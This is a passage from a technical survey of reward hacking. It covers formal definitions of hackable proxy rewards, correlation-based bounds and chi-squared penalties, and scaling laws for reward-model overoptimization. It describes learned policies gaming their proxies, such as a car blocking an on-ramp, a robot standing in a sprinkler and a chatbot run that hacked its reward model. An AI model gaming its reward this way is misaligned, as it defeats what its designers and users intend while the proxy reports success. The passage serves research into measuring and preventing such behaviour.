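The idea of the proof is to change R₁ gradually into −R₁, which reverses every strict ranking. Since returns change continuously, two policies must tie before their order can reverse. At the first new tie, the reward has lost a distinction that R₁ made but has reversed nothing. For instance, if R₁ is [1, 1.5, 2], we can start by lowering the kitchen's reward. The first ties appear at [1, 1.5, 1.5], where the kitchen ties with the bedroom. This reward is unhackable with R₁. If we continue to [1, 1.5, 1.4], the bedroom overtakes the kitchen and the pair becomes hackable.

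The argument needs a path that avoids trivial rewards, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such a path does not always exist. Suppose the robot has only three policies: clean nothing, clean the whole house with probability one half, and clean the whole house. Their visit counts lie on a line, and their returns are 0, s/2 and s, where s is the sum of the three room rewards. Every reward with positive s gives the same order, every reward with negative s gives the reverse, and s = 0 is trivial, so the partner that the argument is meant to produce does not exist.

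The error is a miscount of dimensions. When all visit counts lie on a line, a reward only has to satisfy one linear equation to be trivial. The rewards that satisfy it separate R₁ from −R₁, so every path between the two passes through a trivial reward. Skalse and colleagues counted two equations, which would allow a path that avoids trivial rewards. The corrected theorem requires that the visit counts not be collinear. There are then at least two independent equations, and the rest of the proof works as before. The eight plans satisfy this condition, so the robot's unhackable pairs are unaffected.

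A corollary in the original paper also needs this correction, which the 2026 paper calls minor. Skalse and colleagues state that if a finite set has at least two policies and no ties under R₁, then R₁ has a non-trivial simplification. This fails with exactly two policies, because the only possible new tie makes the reward trivial.

### Why finite sets help little in practice

The proof constructs the partner by changing R₁ just enough to create a tie, so a designer must already know nearly everything about R₁ to write it down. Designers want to leave things out of the proxy, and finite policy sets allow little of that. In a house with 100 equally important rooms, a proxy that leaves out one room and rewards the rest equally is unhackable on the deterministic plans. If the proxy leaves out two rooms, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just those two has a proxy return of 0 and a true return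 of 2, while cleaning any one other room returns 1 under both.

In larger environments, the choice of ties is also limited. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, and found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 conceivable strict orderings of those policies. In each of the 12, they could make two policies tie without making the reward trivial, but a three-way tie always forced the fourth policy to tie too.

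Training also rarely stays within a finite set of policies chosen in advance. Language models sample their answers from a probability distribution, and many reinforcement learning methods adjust action probabilities in small steps. Theorem 2 does apply to the finite list of policies that one training run visits, but nobody knows that list when writing the proxy.

A designer can instead shrink the policy set until a guarantee becomes possible. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove unhackability on a set of two policies, the optimal policy for their corrected proxy and the safe reference policy. The reference policy can't have a higher proxy return than the optimal one, and another theorem shows that the optimal policy's true return is no lower than the reference policy's. This is a useful guarantee about the end of training if the learner finds the optimal policy. It doesn't cover the policies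 that training passes through before then, or a run that stops early.

### Where the proofs use a single, linear reference reward

The mixing proof requires the true reward to rank all policies in a single order, since otherwise there may be no policy that is best under both rewards. It also requires that choosing between two policies by a coin toss has a return equal to the average of their returns. This second condition can fail, for example, when someone judges a robot by its worst day.

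However, the mixing proof doesn't need rewards to attach to single states and actions. Suppose the household assigns 1 to the entire house being clean and 0 to everything else. A robot that tosses one coin to decide whether to clean all three rooms has a true return of 1/2, while a robot that tosses a separate coin for each room has a true return of 1/8. Both robots have the same visit counts, so this return isn't a function of visit counts, and the geometric proof fails unless the state also records which rooms are clean. The mixing proof still works on the set of all non-stationary policies, because a coin toss between two policies averages their returns.

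The geometric proof treats the reference reward as a single vector, r₂. If the people in the house have different reward vectors, a policy change that lowers one person's return may raise another's, and a non-trivial proxy can be equivalent to all of their rewards only if those rewards are equivalent to one another. If the reward changes over time, the theorem applies separately at each date. A proxy that was equivalent to last year's reward is hackable with respect to this year's unless the two years' rewards are equivalent or this year's is trivial.

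The proof also assumes r₂ is the same at every policy. If the robot's cleaning changes how much people care about the attic, a step changes both the visit counts and the reward, so ⟨r₂, v⟩ no longer gives the full change in true return. The local part of the gradient proof still works if the true return is a smooth function of the policy, because it needs only a direction in which one return rises and the other falls. But the extension from aligned gradients to identical rankings of all policies no longer follows, because it relies on the returns being ratios of polynomials and linear in visit counts.

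## Definitions that compare the optimized policy with a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues compare a policy that is optimal for the proxy with a base policy, rather than checking every pair of policies for a reversal. Their base policy represents ordinary behaviour, such as human driving or a language model before reward training.

Their definition has two parts. First, the proxy R̃ must correlate with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

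r = E_base[ (R̃ − J̃(base))/σ̃ · (R − J(base))/σ ] > 0

Here σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and J̃ and J are the returns. Laidlaw and colleagues scale visit counts to add up to 1, so a return is an average reward per visit. Second, a correlated proxy is *hackable* if some policy optimal for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

Each part fixes a problem with the ordering definition. The correlation requirement excludes implausible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. The base policy's return sets a threshold for how bad the outcome must be, whereas the ordering definition treats a reversal between two excellent policies like any other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the new definition less strict. Any proxy that is hackable in this sense also forms a hackable pair with the true reward under the ordering definition,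 unless the base policy is itself optimal for the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose proxies this way in practice. A traffic engineer might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Learned rewards can also fit this description. If a reward model's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

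### A rare action with a high proxy reward

Suppose a system takes a single action, x, y or z.

| Action | Probability under base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.495 | 1 | 1 |
| z | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The correlation is about 0.83 because the two rewards agree on x and y, which make up 99 percent of the base policy's actions. The proxy-optimal policy always picks z. Its proxy return is 2, but its true return is −1, which is lower than the base policy's true return of 0.485, so the proxy is hackable. A designer who inspected 100 of the base policy's actions would see z about once.

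Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. If the cleaning robot has the proxy [1, 1, 0] and the true reward [1, 1, 1], a proxy-optimal policy may skip the kitchen, for a true return of 2. A base policy that cleans each room with probability 0.5 has a true return of 1.5, so the proxy is not hackable. A base policy that cleans each room with probability 0.9 has a true return of 2.7, so the same proxy is hackable. The proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under both base policies (about 0.71 and 0.41).

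The correlation also depends on how a reward is spread over states, even though this does not affect the ordering of policies. For example, suppose a proxy matches the robot's true reward except that it gives 10 more for both actions in the attic and 10 less for both actions in the kitchen. Every policy has the same return under both rewards, but the correlation under the coin-tossing base policy is about 0.06, compared with 1 for an identical proxy.

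Both parts of the definition need a single true reward. The correlation is between the proxy and that reward, and the threshold is the base policy's return under it. If the people in the house valued the rooms differently, a designer would have to calculate the correlation and the threshold separately for each person.

### A lower bound on the true return

If the optimized policy stays close enough to the base policy, the correlation limits how much true return it can lose. Write μ for the scaled visit counts and measure closeness by the chi-squared divergence

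χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base,

summed over all pairs of state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J(π) − J(base))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(base))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The proof first standardizes the proxy and true rewards to Z̃ and Z, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference D = Z̃ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under that policy. Moving to the policy π changes the mean of D by Σ D · (μ_π − μ_base), which is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the mean of Z̃ under π exceeds r times the mean of Z under π by at most that amount, and rearranging gives the bound.

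Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing J̃(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. In the example, λ is about 0.29, and the policy that maximizes this objective picks y about 94 percent of the time and z about 6 percent. Its true return is 0.89, compared with 0.485 for the base policy. For the policy that always picks z, the bound is −1.14, slightly below its true return of −1.

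In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tighten the bound by calculating the worst return a policy could have under any true reward with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy. For always picking z, the worst return is exactly −1. With three actions, only two true rewards match these statistics. One gives z a reward of −1 and the other gives it about 4.45, so a designer cannot tell from the correlation alone whether z is very bad or very good. Liu and colleagues train against the worst case and report better worst-case returns than the original method across five environments.

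Neither bound covers a policy that does something the base policy never does, because the correlation doesn't limit the true reward for that behavior. The designer must also know r, or at least have a safe estimate of it, without being able to observe the true reward. The original bound can also rule out a loss without guaranteeing a gain. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a task where some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

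### Why chi-squared, and why visit counts

Laidlaw and colleagues propose two changes to the usual KL penalty: a different divergence, and a comparison of visit counts instead of action distributions.

KL divergence grows too slowly for rare actions. If the base policy takes an action with probability p, always taking that action gives a KL divergence of log(1/p) but a √χ² of roughly 1/√p. For z these are 4.6 and 9.9. If the base policy picked z once in a million times, they would be 13.8 and 1,000. The larger √χ² penalty matches the possible damage, because an action with probability p can have a true reward about 1/√p standard deviations below average without pushing the variance above 1. In the example, no coefficient on a KL penalty gives a true return above about 0.69, because a penalty strong enough to keep z rare also leaves the policy picking the useless x fairly often.

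Action distributions are a poor guide to how much two policies differ in longer tasks, because small changes add up. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and can move to a bad one permanently. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 1 percent chance of leaving, and a new policy has a 2 percent chance. The KL divergence between their action distributions in that state is only about 0.004. But with γ = 0.99, the good state's share of discounted visits drops from about a half under the base policy to about a third under the new one.

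Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar case to prove that penalties on action distributions cannot guarantee in general that true return improves. Their result covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, and any penalty that increases with the divergence. For every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true return than the base policy.

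For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of distribution give the same divergence, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the distributions to become relevant as developers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in five environments:

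- **Traffic:** The true reward favours short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mix of hand-written and real government strategies.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional controller.
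- **Chatbot:** The proxy is a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The base policy is a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. Standing in a sprinkler makes all the plants look watered, which raises the proxy but not the true reward. The base policy was trained on the true reward but acts at random 10 percent of the time.

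In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without a penalty lowered the true return below the base policy's. In the traffic setting, for example, a car stopped on the on-ramp and blocked everyone behind it, which let the cars already on the highway drive faster.

The researchers then compared KL and chi-squared penalties, applied to action distributions or to visit counts. The table gives the median true return over five runs, and higher is better.

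| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on action distributions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

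In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement comes from using visit counts, since a KL penalty on visit counts reached −48.9. In the tomato task, both changes were necessary, since a KL penalty on visit counts reached only 6.86 and a chi-squared penalty on action distributions reached only 6.24.

The difference for the chatbot was small, and the main benefit was stability. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the base policy's, the chi-squared runs won between 52 and 54 percent of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 percent because one of the five had hacked the proxy.

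These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient using the true return, which a designer normally can't observe. The choice matters a lot in traffic, where dividing the best chi-squared coefficient by four lowered the median from −1.15 thousand to −54.35 thousand. The chatbot's "true" reward is also only a stand-in. The researchers didn't report a model trained on it because they found that enough optimization could hack it too.

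### A definition without policies

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (April 2026) defines hacking by looking at the rewards one state and action at a time. Reward hacking occurs if there is a state s and an action a with

R̂(s, a) ≫ R\*(s, a),

meaning that the proxy far exceeds the true reward there. The paper doesn't say how large the difference must be.

This definition covers overrated actions that no optimized policy would take. If z's proxy reward in the example were 0.9 instead of 2, the proxy would still exceed the true reward by 1.9 at z, but the proxy-optimal policy would always pick y, as the best policy under the true reward does. The proxy would therefore no longer be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

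The error at z could still do some harm during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient methods, which gradually shift probability towards outputs with above-average rewards. If a bad output has a higher proxy reward than the output with the highest true reward, maximizing the proxy can lead to hacking. If its proxy reward is lower than that output's but above the policy's current average, training may stall near the bad output, which slows the rise in true reward. The second case applies to z, which has a proxy reward of 0.9.

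A harmless error can satisfy the pointwise definition too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a large constant ranks all outputs correctly but far exceeds the true reward everywhere. Wahi suggests also reporting how much the gap between proxy and true return has grown since the base policy, which cancels the constant. The gap still depends on the units of the two rewards.

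The pointwise definition, however, does not cover omissions. The proxy [1, 1, 0] never exceeds the true reward [1, 1, 1], so a robot that learns to skip the kitchen does not count as hacking, even if it used to clean the kitchen every day.

The paper's experiments count visits to "trap" cells, which have a high proxy reward but are not the goal. In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps, a standard deep Q-learning agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. The paper's method, which gives rewards less weight when value estimates or simulated annotators disagree, reduced this to 274. But the agent's mean reward was 1.23, while reaching the goal is worth 10, so the low count isn't evidence that the agent did its task.

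### Catastrophic performance

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that Laidlaw and colleagues don't specify which base policy to use. A system can do worse than a very good base policy and still leave people better off than they would be without the system. A single threshold also puts a policy that does slightly worse than the base policy in the same category as one that does enormous damage.

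The paper replaces the base policy with two reference values. The *baseline value* V₀ is the expected true return if nobody deploys an agent and people simply carry on. The *orthogonal value* V⊥ is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, this course of events is independent of the true reward and comes from the probability distribution with the shortest description as a computer program. A performance V is *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

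V ≤ η · V⊥ + (1 − η) · V₀.

A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline value, so this is η-catastrophic only for a tiny η. At η = 1, the agent has lost the whole difference between the two values.

The paper illustrates this difference with a Minecraft player who has spent a long time building a city. A random arrangement of blocks has a short description but almost certainly contains no city. The value of such an arrangement is roughly what remains if an agent undoes all the player's work. That is still far better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spiders. The argument that simple distributions are bad in Minecraft is informal and depends on using an ordinary programming language. In a simpler grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance is 0.5-catastrophic at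 3.9 or below.

No proxy appears in this definition, so it also covers failures that have nothing to do with a flawed reward. The three definitions therefore disagree in cases like these:

| Case | Hackable correlated proxy? | Pointwise hacking? | Seriously catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's proxy is the true reward plus 100 for every action | no | yes | no |
| The proxy leaves out the kitchen, the base policy cleans each room 90 percent of the time, and nobody cleans without a robot | yes | no | no |
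| The training reward is correct, but training regularly produces agents that demolish the city | no | no | yes |

The third verdict depends on what training regularly produces because V is an average over the whole design process, including the designer's uncertainty about the true reward. The paper still assumes one fixed true reward, since it supposes that the designer could write down a complete reward function given enough time. The uncertainty is about which function that would be. Averaging over one designer's possible reward functions gives a single baseline value and a single threshold. For several people with different rewards, someone would first have to decide how much weight each person gets.

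## Performance curves measured against a gold reward

With the definitions so far, a designer can work out whether optimizing a proxy could lower the true return, but not how much optimization that takes. To find out, someone has to score policies under the true reward at many points during optimization. This is expensive if people do the scoring, because the differences are small, so every point on the curve needs many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead of people. Many later measurements of overoptimization reuse their design.

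### A reward model in place of human judges

The experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a gold model and freeze it. Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project.
2. Let the gold model label comparisons. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for testing.
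3. Train smaller reward models on these labels. These are the proxies, and they had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize a policy against one proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and no KL penalty.
5. Score the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model, and plot both scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy.

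The researchers shifted all scores so that the base policy averages 0 and scaled the gold scores to have variance 1.

The square root makes the early part of the curve roughly straight. If the coin-tossing robot is the base policy, raising its probability of cleaning the attic and the bedroom from 0.5 to 0.6 each gives a KL divergence of 0.040. Raising both probabilities to 0.7 instead doubles the change, but the KL divergence is 0.165, about four times as much. Its square root doubles from 0.20 to 0.41, as does the average number of extra rooms cleaned.

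For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the distribution of u, the fraction of all possible answers with a lower proxy score than the chosen one. With a single random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. With the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the formula is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. This derivation assumes that no single answer has an appreciable probability. In general the formula is only an upper bound, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) both state. For the robot with eight plans, the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100, but no policy can be further than log 8, or 2.08, from the coin-tossing robot. Long answers from a language model rarely repeat, so the error there should be much smaller.

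### The fitted curves and their peaks

The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas for the gold score and settled on one for each method:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α controls the initial rise and β controls how quickly the curve bends down.

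The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β. The gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

As an invented example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold score then depends on n as follows.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
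|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Ten samples give most of the benefit. After the peak, the gold score falls slowly as the number of samples grows, and it would take about 24 million samples to bring it back to zero.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The score peaks there, at a height of βd. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e ≈ 2.72 times as far out as the peak. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, and its height is 0.90.

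The best-of-n formula passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 was a prediction. For reinforcement learning, they checked only whether fits to the early part of a run extrapolated to the rest. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope but extrapolated substantially worse.

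The proxy score itself was hard to fit well, and neither formula is derived from a theory of reward models. Wahi also points out that a proxy can be imperfect without producing a curve of this shape.

### How the curves depend on the proxy

Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could hold α constant across all sizes. With α fixed, a modest change in β moves the peak substantially. In the example with α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 0.90 to 1.55.

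More data also raised the gold scores, but α and β followed no equally clean trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score a lot, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as small ones to clearly beat chance. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other internal OpenAI results and may be an artifact of their set-up.

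They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. With only two sizes compared, these results are weak evidence of a trend.

The curves can't be used to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning reached the same improvement, and later the same deterioration, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers suspect that this depends on their training settings.

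### Direct alignment algorithms

Some training methods use no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Under a KL penalty with coefficient c, the ideal policy's probability of each answer is proportional to the base policy's probability times e^(reward/c). The reward of an answer is therefore c times the logarithm of the ratio of the ideal policy's probability to the base policy's, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy directly to the human comparisons.

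In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty coefficients for each method. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, and the model's win rate replaced the gold score.

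Here too, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose KL penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so these data don't favour the logarithm. Neither formula can hold at large d, because both eventually give negative win rates.

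The results are also harder to interpret as overoptimization. Without a separate proxy, there is no proxy score to plot next to the win rate, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking isn't well defined for these methods. They checked how accurately each policy's implied reward ranks pairs of answers. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate.

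### A bound from the data and the KL budget

How far one should optimize a proxy presumably depends on how much data went into it, but the original experiments gave no clean law for this relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model. The model has a large set of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. A dataset compares M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. The base policy picks admissible answers without regard to reward, so its expected gold reward is μ. An optimized policy may use the comparisons but must stay within a KL divergence of K from the base policy.

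Whatever the policy does, its expected gain in gold reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Each term in the minimum has its own short proof.

The first proof limits what the KL budget can buy. Under the base policy, the reward of the chosen answer is independent of the choice. A standard inequality for relative entropy then gives, for every positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

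The second proof bounds how much the policy can learn from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of those are admissible. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gives an average reward of μ. At best, then, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, which on average exceeds μ by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

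This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is admissible (p = 1), it is 3.77σ with 600 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000, an increase of 37 percent for 500 times as much data.

To show that the bound is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, they can fully rank 774 answers. The policy then draws a random group of at most e^K admissible answers from the ranked ones and picks the best. Picking a specific answer from a group of s, instead of a random one, has a KL divergence of log s, which is at most K, so the policy stays within the budget. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2 at most.

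The same bounds hold, up to constants, when labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and the loss from choosing by this ranking shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate.

This suggests letting the KL budget K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves part of the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can increase by about 2.3 units of KL divergence. For best-of-n, where the divergence is roughly log n − 1, the number of samples can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula gives only a growth rate, not a recommended budget, because p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured for a real dataset.

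In this model, however, the curve of expected gold reward against K levels off but never falls. The proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the data, so its average over the chosen answers always equals their average gold reward. Exceeding the budget is risky because real proxies are not ideal estimates of this kind.

### Testing the bound with a larger gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, generated 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, adding all the comparisons for a prompt at once. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

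They then fitted the function a + b·f(M) to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variance, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. With √log M, the figures for the two larger proxies were 98.9 and 97.2 percent. Replacing best-of-n with an idealized version of KL-penalized training hardly changed the results.

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the amount of data, but the evidence for √log M over log M is thin, because the two functions are almost linearly related between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, 33.6 percent of which were reversed, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

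The gold scores weren't normally distributed for the four prompts the researchers examined, so the law seems to hold even when the model's assumptions aren't fully met. The advice about the budget is less well supported, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

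### What a gold score can show

In ordinary training, a developer sees the proxy score rise but has to guess what is happening to the true reward. If a gold model defines the true reward, the developer can measure that reward for any answer from any checkpoint. Where the gold reward falls as the proxy score rises, any two checkpoints show that the two rewards are a hackable pair, and the curve shows how much gold reward is lost.

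The gold model is a single frozen function, so it satisfies all five assumptions behind the phrase "true reward", and the experiment can't test any of them. The main limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the set-up captures the gap between a proxy and the labels but not between the labels and what people actually want.

A gold model's agreement with people has to be measured separately. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2 percent of held-out human preferences. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) justifies its gold model by noting that it is much larger than the proxies. The size difference makes it likely that the proxies will miss something in the gold score, but it doesn't make the gold score match human preferences more closely.

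A riddle in the original experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the problem. With n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes that damage passing vehicles, which counts as an improvement under the gold reward because its score was 0.55.

A gold judge may also agree with people less often on optimized answers than on the texts used to check it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for short stories. It agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes, all on stories written by people. They then used two kinds of smaller judge to train story-writing models. In seven of eight settings, the gold judge rated models trained with judges that answered at once above models trained with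 judges that reasoned first. When a different large model compared the best stories from two of these settings, it preferred those from the first group in 42 of 80 cases, which is compatible with no difference. In one of these two settings, 94 percent of the highly rated stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues therefore present their ranking as conditional on the gold judge.

One way around the problem is to use people after all, but only near the base policy. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, work with texts that several people have rated. They prove that, for small KL divergence, shifting probability towards texts with high proxy scores changes the average human rating by about

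A√KL + B·KL.

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve, with α = A and β = −B. A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. If the correlation is perfect, the term containing A equals the σ√(2K) in the bound above.

The formula is reliable only at small KL divergences. For the three actions of the previous section, where the rare action z has a high proxy reward and a negative true reward, it gives 0.61d − 0.18d². This is accurate to within about 2 percent at a divergence of 0.03, but it peaks at a divergence of 2.9, whereas the true return peaks at 0.28. Choi and colleagues make no predictions beyond 0.10, and by the best-of-n formula above, even picking the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19. Their human standard averages over raters, so it is still a single number for each text.

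### Label noise is not disagreement

Gao and colleagues' labels contained no errors, whereas real annotators often contradict one another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They added a version with 25 percent of the labels flipped at random to simulate disagreement between annotators, who typically agree 60 to 75 percent of the time. The 25 percent figure is plausible, since two annotators who each independently flip a quarter of their labels would agree in 62.5 percent of cases.

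Random label flips reproduce the rate of disagreement but not its structure. Suppose a robot has time to clean only the attic or the kitchen, and 75 percent of the labels in a dataset prefer the kitchen. One explanation is that everyone prefers the kitchen and a quarter of the labels are mistakes. The mistakes average out with more labels, and a robot that always cleans the kitchen gives everyone what they want. The other explanation is that a quarter of the residents prefer the attic. Their labels are not mistakes, however much data is collected, and a robot that always cleans the kitchen never gives them what they want.

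A record of who gave each label would help distinguish the two cases. Someone who slips at random will sometimes contradict their own earlier answer, while someone who prefers the attic will choose it again and will probably differ from the others on related questions too. Flipping labels at random removes these patterns. The Bradley–Terry noise used by Aouad and colleagues is more realistic in that it mostly reverses close calls, but it still scatters the errors around a single gold score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which also uses a gold model, acknowledges that models judge more consistently than people do.

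The scoring has the same limitation. Even in the runs with flipped labels, Coste and colleagues evaluated every policy with the original, noise-free gold model. That is right if the flips are mistakes, because the annotators were then trying to report the gold score. If the flips represent people with other preferences, the curve shows how well the policy serves those who agree with the gold model, and separate curves are needed to show how well it serves everyone else.

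## Why the true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues' formulas fit the rise and fall of the gold score but don't explain it. Two papers offer explanations, one based on the limits on what a policy can do and the other on rare, very large errors in the proxy.

### Optimization turns when it reaches a limit

Karwowski and colleagues follow training as a path through the polytope of visit counts. As in the geometric proof of Theorem 1, they measure the difference between two rewards by the angle between them, counting only the parts of each reward that affect the ranking of policies.

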